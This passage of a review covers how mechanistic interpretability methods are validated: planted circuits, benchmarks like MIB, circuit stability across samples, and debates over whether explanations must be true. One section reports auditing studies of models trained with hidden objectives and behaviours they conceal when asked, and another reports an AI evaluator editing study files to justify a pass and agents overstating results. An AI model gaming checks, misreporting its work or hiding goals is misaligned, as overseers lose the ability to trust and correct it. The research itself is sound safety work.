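A different task might also have produced better answers. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If the processor had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step, the lesions might have singled out the parts that perform it. Jonas and Kording accept this, and add that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for one. But they reply that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that requires only one kind of computation. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell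 research, suggests that the study of gene regulation may similarly have plenty of data but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

People who study neural networks can isolate behaviours much more easily. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote thousands of sentences that differ only in which name occurs twice. The failures on the chip therefore don't show that the same methods would fail on networks, and the methods need separate positive controls there.

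### Networks with a built-in answer

A program called Tracr provides such controls. A researcher writes a short algorithm in RASP, a language designed around the operations of a transformer, and Tracr converts it into a transformer that carries out exactly those steps.

One of these algorithms calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "x a x x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. An attention head in the next layer then attends equally to every position up to the current one, which averages the marks. Anyone who tests a method on this network knows which two components the method should find and what each one does.

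The weights of compiled networks look nothing like those that ordinary training produces. To provide more realistic test networks, InterpBench uses transformers trained to imitate compiled ones. The training rewards each transformer when swapping activations between inputs has the same effect as the matching swap in the compiled network, and penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe the resulting weights and activations as close to those of naturally trained transformers.

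Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks to test whether language models can explain a circuit that someone else has already located. The language model observes a component, proposes what it does, writes code to test the idea by intervening, and tries again if the test fails. It then assigns the component one of five roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right role for 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Writing detailed descriptions was harder, and no model averaged more than 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

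Gemini 3.1 Pro described what the whole circuit computes most accurately, getting 83% correct. This is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it seems, because the models also saw examples of the network's inputs and outputs and could have guessed some of the tasks from those. The circuits are also tiny, averaging two components each.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with public leaderboards. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a network represents a particular variable. The tasks include choosing between two names, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Most of the networks are ordinary language models such as GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1.

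Nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so the first track scores faithfulness instead. For a circuit C in a network N, let m be how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to an altered input, and let ∅ be the network with everything ablated. Then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

which is 1 when the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the network does. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes. The performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over those sizes, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|. A high CPR is good for finding parts that help with the task, while a CMD near 0 means that the circuits behave like the network.

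The benchmark also has one positive control, a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a simplified version of the name circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method for ranking connections | Known circuit (1 is best) | CMD, names, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | CMD, names, Qwen 2.5 (0 is best) |
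|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at several points between two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradients at one point, with activations from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradients at one point, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The gradient methods passed the control reasonably well. Patching every connection separately did worse than guessing on the known circuit, even though it measures exactly what the gradient methods only estimate and was the most faithful method on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The method scored 0.28, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.72, which means the measurements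 did contain information about the circuit.

Using average activations made the circuits much less faithful in GPT-2 small but recovered the known circuit slightly better. A method's faithfulness score therefore can't replace a positive control. This doesn't prove that faithfulness is a poor guide to the true mechanism, because the columns describe different networks.

Later work has mostly improved the faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the rankings of several methods raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for one of the strongest gradient methods. At 2.43, the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole network does, presumably because they left out parts that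 work against that answer. None of the entries has a score for recovering the known circuit.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its method, which accounts for interactions, with an earlier one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot in this way. The new method's average CMD was about 0.24, against 0.92 for MAttr. These are good results for matching a network's behaviour, but they don't show whether either method finds the right components.

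### Looking for a variable that may not exist

The second track uses interchange interventions. To calculate 17 + 25, a person carries a 1 into the tens column, but 30 + 47 needs no carry. If a network has a "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The methods did poorly on this task. The best of the original methods averaged 54% across the layers of Llama 3.1, and results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have a carry variable at all, or may represent it in a form that the methods can't find. A positive control could help distinguish these explanations, but this track doesn't include one.

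Scores were higher for facts about cities, such as which continent a city is on. A method that learns directions using the proposed algorithm did best overall, while SAE features did no better than single neurons. In the competition, adding a nonlinear step to the training raised the average score for continents in Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on random networks.

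### When a better score picks a worse circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took known circuits from ten InterpBench networks and replaced some of the connections with others, keeping the size the same. They then checked whether the more faithful of two circuits also matched the network's answers more often on new inputs.

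When the researchers filled in the missing connections with activations from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they used zeros instead, the figure reached 70% in two tasks. In one of those tasks, an altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 72% of comparisons. Those altered circuits gave the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the known circuit did.

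Geng and colleagues attribute such mistakes partly to the unfamiliar inputs that the remaining components receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 mistakes they selected for this test.

Their standard for "better" has a similar weakness. It also runs circuits with activations borrowed from other inputs, which favours faithfulness scores that use the same replacements, and it measures behaviour rather than mechanism. But by this standard the known circuits gave the network's answers at least 97% of the time, so a score is clearly wrong if it ranks a known circuit below one that does 61 points worse. In ordinary language models, too, the worse of two circuits found by the same search method was rated more faithful in 13% to 24% of pairs on four tasks.

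### Finding a hidden property

Some positive controls test a whole investigation. Researchers train a language model to have a hidden property, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, language models often learn from a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers taught a model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others on the list, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

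Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data discovered its hidden aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not discover it. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the restricted one.

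*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more directly, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and don't reveal it when asked. An automated investigator tries to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model, especially those in which another language model writes a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that revealed useful evidence on their own didn't make the investigator more successful, so a tool can pass a narrow positive control and still add little to an investigation.

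### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

Planted mechanisms are probably easier to find than learned ones. InterpBench's training penalises contributions from outside the circuit, which discourages the kind of backup heads that made the ablations in GPT-2 small misleading. The training also uses interchange interventions, and many of the methods under test rely on similar interventions. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours taught through written documents were easier to find than those taught through example conversations, and nobody knows which kind is closer to a behaviour that arises by accident.

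A method can be much less reliable in an ordinary network than in one whose mechanism is known, even with the same error rates, if the circuit is a smaller part of the ordinary network. The same problem arises when searching for a few disease genes among thousands. If a method finds 80% of a circuit's connections and wrongly includes 5% of the others, 64% of the connections it selects are correct when 100 of 1,000 belong to the circuit, but only 14% are when 10 do.

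Researchers may also tune a method to the benchmark. MIB has private test sets with names that don't appear in the public ones, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising examples, but people can still develop methods that suit its particular tasks and models. As with engineering models, a test that differs in kind from those used for tuning is more informative. Khan and colleagues ran such a test by applying their procedure to a circuit for adding three numbers in an ordinary Llama model. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, as judged against an earlier analysis by other researchers, which could itself be wrong.

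Failures are often easier to interpret than successes. If a method can't find a known mechanism in a small, clean network, we have little reason to trust it in a large, messy one, unless the method depends on a property that only ordinary networks have. A success shows that the method can work, but how strongly it supports trusting the method in a new case depends on how similar that case is to the control. Researchers can make the control more similar by planting a known mechanism in a copy of the model they want to explain, then checking whether the method finds it among everything else the model has learned.

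## Does the same explanation come out when the study is repeated?

For most networks nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers can't check an explanation against it. They can still repeat the study and see whether they get the same explanation again. What a match means depends on what they change:

| What changes | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same code and data) | The reported results really come from the code |
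| The sample of inputs | The explanation doesn't depend on which examples the researchers happened to use |
| The analysis choices | The explanation doesn't depend on their method or settings |
| The network, retrained from a new random start | This kind of training tends to produce the mechanism |
| The architecture | Networks of different designs arrive at the same mechanism |

A mismatch is evidence against only the claim in its own row. If a mechanic finds that a car stalls because of a cracked hose, an intact hose in another car of the same model doesn't make that diagnosis wrong. Similarly, an explanation of one network can be right even if a retrained copy works differently. But if the explanation changes when the researcher swaps a few example sentences for similar ones, it is doubtful even for the original network.

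### Running the same code again

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 studies, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the agents' studies redid published work, and the other half explored open questions.

Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check. One human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. Another agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

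The 90% figure overstates how often results fail to replicate. One of the checks is for redundant code, which is harmless, and a study passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluator. AI agents wrote two-thirds of the studies, so the figure is also weak evidence about published papers.

Three of the paper's authors each checked a share of the studies by hand, using the same checklist as the evaluator, and the evaluator agreed with them on more than 80% of the items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others, though some of those were differences of interpretation. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%. Early versions sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, so the team restricted the evaluator's access.

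### New examples

To compare the circuits from two runs, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one circuit has connections a, b, c and d, and another has c, d and e, they share two of the five distinct connections, so their Jaccard index is 0.4. Identical circuits score 1. Two circuits of ten connections each that share eight score only 8/12, or 0.67, even though 80% of each circuit's connections are also in the other.

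*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applied it to a popular family of methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, average the estimates over many inputs, and keep the highest-scoring connections. The tasks were choosing between two names, making a verb agree with its noun, and choosing a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters.

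To imitate drawing new samples, they used the bootstrap, which builds a new dataset by picking examples at random from the original one, so some examples can appear several times and others not at all. They ran the whole method on 100 of these datasets. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts (for two of the three tasks).

| Change | Mean Jaccard index | Range across models and tasks |
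|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.33 to 1.00 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.89 |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. This is far more than expected by chance, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and two random circuits of 30 connections would usually share none. But more than a quarter of a circuit's connections could still change with another sample.

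Part of the reason is that a connection's importance really differs between inputs. Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects with gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Since the method keeps only the top connections, a small change in the averages can move a connection above or below the cut-off.

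Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the gap between the table's first two rows suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way. Many of the bootstrap circuits were also poor explanations. In the Llama models, the circuits for names and verbs gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of inputs, so low overlap between them is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour. The later-year task provides better evidence, because the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on only 21% of inputs but still had overlaps of just 0.42 and 0.33.

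Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They report figures for eight combinations of model and task, and only GPT-2 small on verbs meets this standard.

### New settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings, such as how it estimates importance and whether it takes the mean or the median over inputs. They ran seven versions on one of the Llama models and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, where circuits of six and nine connections had one in common. On the later-year task, it was 0.086, where circuits of 10 and 28 connections had three in common.

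Differences in size explain some of this, since a circuit of 10 scores at most 0.36 against one of 28, even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The name circuits also matched the model poorly, disagreeing with it on at least 69% of inputs. But six of the seven later-year circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs, including the pair with only three connections in common. By that measure the six are equally good explanations, and the results give no other reason to prefer one of them.

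In another test, they corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and in GPT-2 small the overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Some change is expected, because only a small disturbance measures something close to a local sensitivity. A circuit found with one amount of noise may be correct only for disturbances of that size.

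Varying all the settings together on the later-year task produced 330 circuits for GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, 94 appeared in at least 30%, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. So the circuits seem to have a small stable core, while most of their other connections vary. Reporting how often each connection appears would show this, which reporting a single circuit cannot do.

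### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of counting into a procedure that works with any method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Keep the components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs, and leave out all the others.

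The procedure comes with a guarantee about small changes to the dataset. Suppose someone replaces r of the examples. In a share pʳ of the runs, the random deletions remove all r of them, so those runs come out exactly as before. The replacement can therefore change the share of runs that include a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that appeared in more than a share τ of the runs will still appear in more than half of them if

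τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2.

In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. With these values, replacing one example could lower a component's share from 95% to 55% at worst, and replacing two could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one replacement. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the true shares are estimated from 1,000 runs.

Anani and colleagues prove that a component that passed the 95% threshold keeps a majority when the dataset is edited, which is weaker than their claim that the circuit stays unchanged. The component's share could fall to 55%, below the threshold, so someone who repeated the procedure on the edited dataset could get a smaller circuit.

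For language tasks, the guarantee covers up to 59 changes, with p raised to as much as 0.99. The datasets had 100 prompts, so at that setting an average run would use one prompt, and about 37% of runs would use none. Changes to the dataset rarely affect a run that uses so little of it.

They also repeated the whole procedure 40 times with new random seeds, on 100 classes of photograph, and got a mean overlap of 0.973. This test is easy to pass because the photographs and the network stayed the same. Only the random deletions changed, and averaging over 1,000 runs removes most of their effect. The ordinary method involves no random deletions, so it should return the same circuit every time on the same photographs. In a harder test, which found the circuits again using photographs from other collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones did. This is better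 evidence that the procedure helps.

Their accuracy results also call for caution. On one collection of difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% and the certified circuits 94%. But they tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. A circuit that recognises photographs the network gets wrong is also a poor description of what the network does.

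A stable circuit may still be one of many that fit equally well. In the two-path network, a method that always checks neuron A first returns A for every sample and never B. If the method picks A in half the runs and B in the other half, neither reaches the 95% threshold, so the certified circuit contains neither. Conversely, Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits fit equally well, because some of it may come from noise that more data would remove.

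### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit may also change between samples because the network handles different examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, began with a deliberate mixture. Half of their examples were additions, and half were questions about which object is in which box. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found one circuit for the additions, one for the boxes and one for the mixture, then measured how faithful each was (1 matches the model):

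| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well as the separate ones, but only 28% of its connections were in both of them. Another 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit. A researcher who saw only the last row might think the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

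Rai and colleagues looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as the name task with two or three people, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit was faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits was, and in 7 pairs, neither was. In a Qwen model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

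The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When a circuit works in only one direction, one variant may use part of the mechanism for the other. Some failures may also come from unstable searches. Rai and colleagues resampled the test questions to allow for chance, but the bootstrap results suggest that a second circuit found on new examples of the *same* variant might sometimes fail too.

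The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether each worked on the other's examples. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. Two circuits can share most of their connections and still fail on each other's examples, so a repeated study should compare what the circuits do as well as which parts they contain.

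To separate mechanisms, Rai and colleagues suggest recording which connections matter for each example, grouping examples with similar patterns, and finding a circuit for each group. This method separated the mixed tasks completely. It also put at least 87% of the examples from the seven pairs into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits divided clearly by variant in four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs of variants, the groups were no more informative than random ones. Within a task, they also set the number of groups to the number of variants, which nobody would know for a new dataset. The method can suggest that a task involves several mechanisms, but it can't yet show how many.

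### Features that don't come back

An SAE starts training from random values, so researchers can repeat the analysis of a network by training another SAE with a new random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features.

Ghosh and colleagues studied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired up the features of the two SAEs twice, once by the encoder's weights and once by the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as reproduced if both pairings matched it to the same reference feature and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the share of features reproduced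 for two types of SAE on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, even though most of their features didn't match. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't indicate that the same features will appear when the study is repeated, just as it didn't indicate that SAEs had found the true features in artificial data.

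The threshold of 0.7 is strict, but weaker matches can be meaningless. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, automatic descriptions linked one feature to cancer and other medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

Even these percentages may overstate the agreement. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching features have the same position number in dictionaries of many thousands of features, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random values. With different starting values, fewer features might match. The percentages also rise steadily with more data, so they don't show where agreement would stop rising. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features would eventually match under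 certain conditions, but one of these, that the best possible SAE is unique apart from the order of its features, is an identifiability assumption that more data can't make true.

More encouragingly, according to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that these features cluster in small subspaces that do recur. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same flat field using axes that point in different directions. If the finding holds up, it is safer to claim that the model represents a piece of information somewhere in a subspace than that a particular feature represents it, although a subspace is harder to label.

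### Retrained networks and other architectures

All the tests so far leave the network unchanged. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit research examines one model, often at a single point in its training. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, it is usually unknown whether the circuit also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy of GPT-2 small trained with another seed, or in the same model earlier in training.

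In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training and across model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent. This is some reason to expect an algorithm to recur more often than the exact attention heads that carry it out.

Even at this level, the same explanation does not always recur. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which networks close to acquiring an ability split into groups depending on the random seed, and the groups differed in their internal mechanisms and in their behaviour on new kinds of input. Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models suggested that architecture can matter too. An explanation of how language models do something may therefore be true of only one family of them.

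Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how training produces a mechanism, instead of only examining the finished model. An account of the training process would apply to every model it produces, and researchers could test its predictions before or during training. They suggest judging progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties, then correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training that gives the properties they want. They cite some evidence that prediction is possible. In one study, researchers could predict what a model would finally memorise better from partly trained copies of it than from smaller, fully trained models. But they acknowledge that researchers can also make successful predictions by fitting a curve to past training runs, without understanding the mechanism.

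Their argument is convincing for claims about models in general. It is less relevant to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to use, because they need an explanation of that model, whether or not it holds for others. Retraining is also expensive, so few researchers can retrain a very large model to see which mechanisms reappear.

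## Must an explanation be true, or only useful?

Several circuits can fit a network equally well, and a new sample of inputs can turn up another, so it's reasonable to ask whether it matters which one is right. Realists think a network computes its answers in a particular way, and that an explanation should describe that way. Pragmatists judge an explanation by how well it lets people predict and control the network. Pluralists accept several explanations of the same behaviour, each suited to a different purpose.

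### The realist case

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call this idealised account the ur-explanation, and think researchers should try to extract it. A circuit that gives the same outputs as the network is behaviourally faithful, but to be explanatorily faithful it must also closely match the network's activations at every layer.

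Truth can't be the only requirement, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of every step a network carried out on an input is always available as a perfectly accurate explanation. The record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input, but for a large model it is too long to help anyone understand the model. They want explanations that people can also follow, and they acknowledge that they are assuming such explanations exist, though a network might rely on concepts that no human could grasp.

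Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend scientific theories. Satellite navigation relies on predictions from relativity, and its success would be an extraordinary coincidence if relativity were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to networks, whose accurate predictions about new cases would be a miracle if the networks hadn't learned something about the real structure of the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and changing those activations has the expected effects, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong.

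Inferring that an explanation is true because it succeeds works only if wrong explanations rarely succeed. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, so a wrong explanation can succeed in this way too. The inference also depends on the base rate, the share of candidate explanations that are right. If very few are, most of the successful ones can still be wrong, as in the search for a few disease genes among thousands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a probabilistic version of the argument that accounts for the base rate, but they don't estimate that rate for explanations of networks.

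They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. This doesn't follow, because the argument shows at most that a successful explanation is approximately right, and two different explanations could both be approximately right. They suggest the hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues as a practical test of explanatory faithfulness, but concede that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak. The circuit for choosing between two names, probably the best known in the field, failed all three strict tests.

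### The pragmatist argument

Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic stance as one way to live with the many explanations they found. One can set out the argument for it in four steps:

1. People want explanations of a network so that they can predict what it will do, change it or make decisions about it.
2. An explanation is good enough for this if it gives the right answers in the cases that matter.
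3. If two explanations give the same answers in all of those cases, choosing the wrong one does no harm.
4. So nobody needs to find out which of them is true.

Some realists would reject the first step, because scientists often just want to know how something works. But even someone with purely practical aims has a problem, because the cases that matter may be untested.

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) gives a medical example. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons were an effective remedy for scurvy, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century, because people boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

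Suppose one doctor believed lemons cured scurvy because they are acidic, and another credited some delicate substance in them. Both would have predicted that fresh lemons work, so on a ship with fresh lemons, the wrong explanation would have been as useful as the right one. But boiled lemon juice is still sour, so the first doctor would have approved it, while the second would have worried that boiling had destroyed the substance.

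The same thing can happen with a network. GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, which ends "John gave a drink to", with "Mary". It might do this by excluding the name that occurs twice, or by excluding the most recent name. The two rules agree on every sentence of this form, but they differ if an extra sentence in the middle mentions Mary again. Both names then occur twice, so the first rule leaves no name to choose. The most recent name is still John, so the second rule predicts no more errors than usual. In Wang and colleagues' test, errors became much more common, which counts against the second rule, although the model still did better than guessing.

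A pragmatist can fairly answer that both examples only show the need to test more cases, but for some purposes people need to know which explanation is right. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour has to know everything that produces it. In the two-path network, someone who believed that neuron A alone produced the output could delete that neuron and change nothing. Someone who wants to show that a network contains no harmful mechanism has to rule out all the alternatives, so one adequate explanation isn't enough.

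For other purposes the choice doesn't matter, which is how Méloux and colleagues read the dispute over dormant pathways. A direction that controls the output is useful for steering the model, even if the model doesn't normally use it. If every explanation that has survived testing leads to the same decision, one can make that decision without choosing between them, much as modellers trust a prediction when every well-fitting parameter set gives the same one.

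### Several explanations for several purposes

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take a strongly pluralist position. One can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics or by tracing sunlight through raindrops, and which is better depends on the question. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, because people ask for different things in different contexts.

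Boge and Mosig describe a case in which particle physicists had trained a network to distinguish signals from background noise and wanted to know whether it had learned certain physical quantities. Adding those quantities to its data hardly improved its performance, but statistically removing the information about them made its performance collapse. This is good evidence that the network had learned the quantities, but it doesn't show how the network stores or computes them. Identifying a circuit might explain that without competing with the explanation of what the network learned.

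Realists and pluralists disagree less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. They accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. A realist can hold this view and still insist that each explanation be accurate at its own scale, just as a street map and a motorway map of the same city can both be accurate.

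But pluralism doesn't remove every conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They found many such pairs in their small networks. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. There is more hope of choosing between explanations of a network, because researchers can intervene on its parts. Intervening was enough to distinguish the rival explanations of the two-path network.

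### Explanatory virtues

When the evidence doesn't decide between rival explanations, scientists often prefer the one with more explanatory virtues. Commonly proposed virtues include simplicity, precision and unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), uses explanatory virtues to compare methods for explaining neural networks.

A precise explanation makes narrow predictions. Suppose one explanation implies that a model will answer "6", and another implies only that it will answer with a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. If the model answers "6", the odds shift by a factor of 10 in favor of the first explanation. Precision is therefore a reason to believe an explanation if its predictions come true.

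Simplicity usually has to be traded against accuracy. Schuster and Boge cite a proposal by the philosopher Anders Søgaard to minimise a weighted sum of the two:

score = mismatch with the network + w × size of the explanation.

Suppose one circuit has 5 parts and disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs, while another has 20 parts and disagrees on 2%. If each part adds a penalty w to the disagreement rate, their scores are 0.10 + 5w and 0.02 + 20w. Lower is better, so the smaller circuit scores better if w is above about 0.005. Nothing in the network determines w. Schuster and Boge suggest that an engineer looking for a bug should want more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

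An explanation unifies if it accounts for many behaviours with one pattern. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought this was how explanations produce understanding. Unification also has a practical advantage, because an account of an attention head that covers ten tasks can fail on any of them. If it holds on all ten, it has passed more tests than an account that covers only one.

None of these virtues can separate symmetric rivals. If swapping two parts leaves the network unchanged but turns explanation e into explanation e′, as with the two single-neuron circuits in the two-path network, any score V that ignores the labels of the parts must give

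V(e) = V(e′),

however many virtues it combines. One can break the tie only with a preference for a label, which would be arbitrary. It is better to look for a wider explanation that includes both parts, or to report both rivals.

### Results on practical tasks

If usefulness is the standard, researchers should measure it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares probes built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with simple probes trained directly on a model's activations. The researchers reasoned that if SAE features correspond to the model's real concepts, SAE probes should have an advantage when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training data. The SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods didn't consistently improve the results. When the researchers tried simple methods for other tasks, such as exposing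 spurious correlations in a dataset, some of the SAE probes' apparent advantages disappeared.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. SAE probes for harmful intent in users' requests coped worse with unfamiliar kinds of data than ordinary linear probes did, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a wider shift away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would judge its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more ambitious practical goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Barez and colleagues now list pragmatic interpretability and the search for complete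 mechanistic understanding as separate research programmes.

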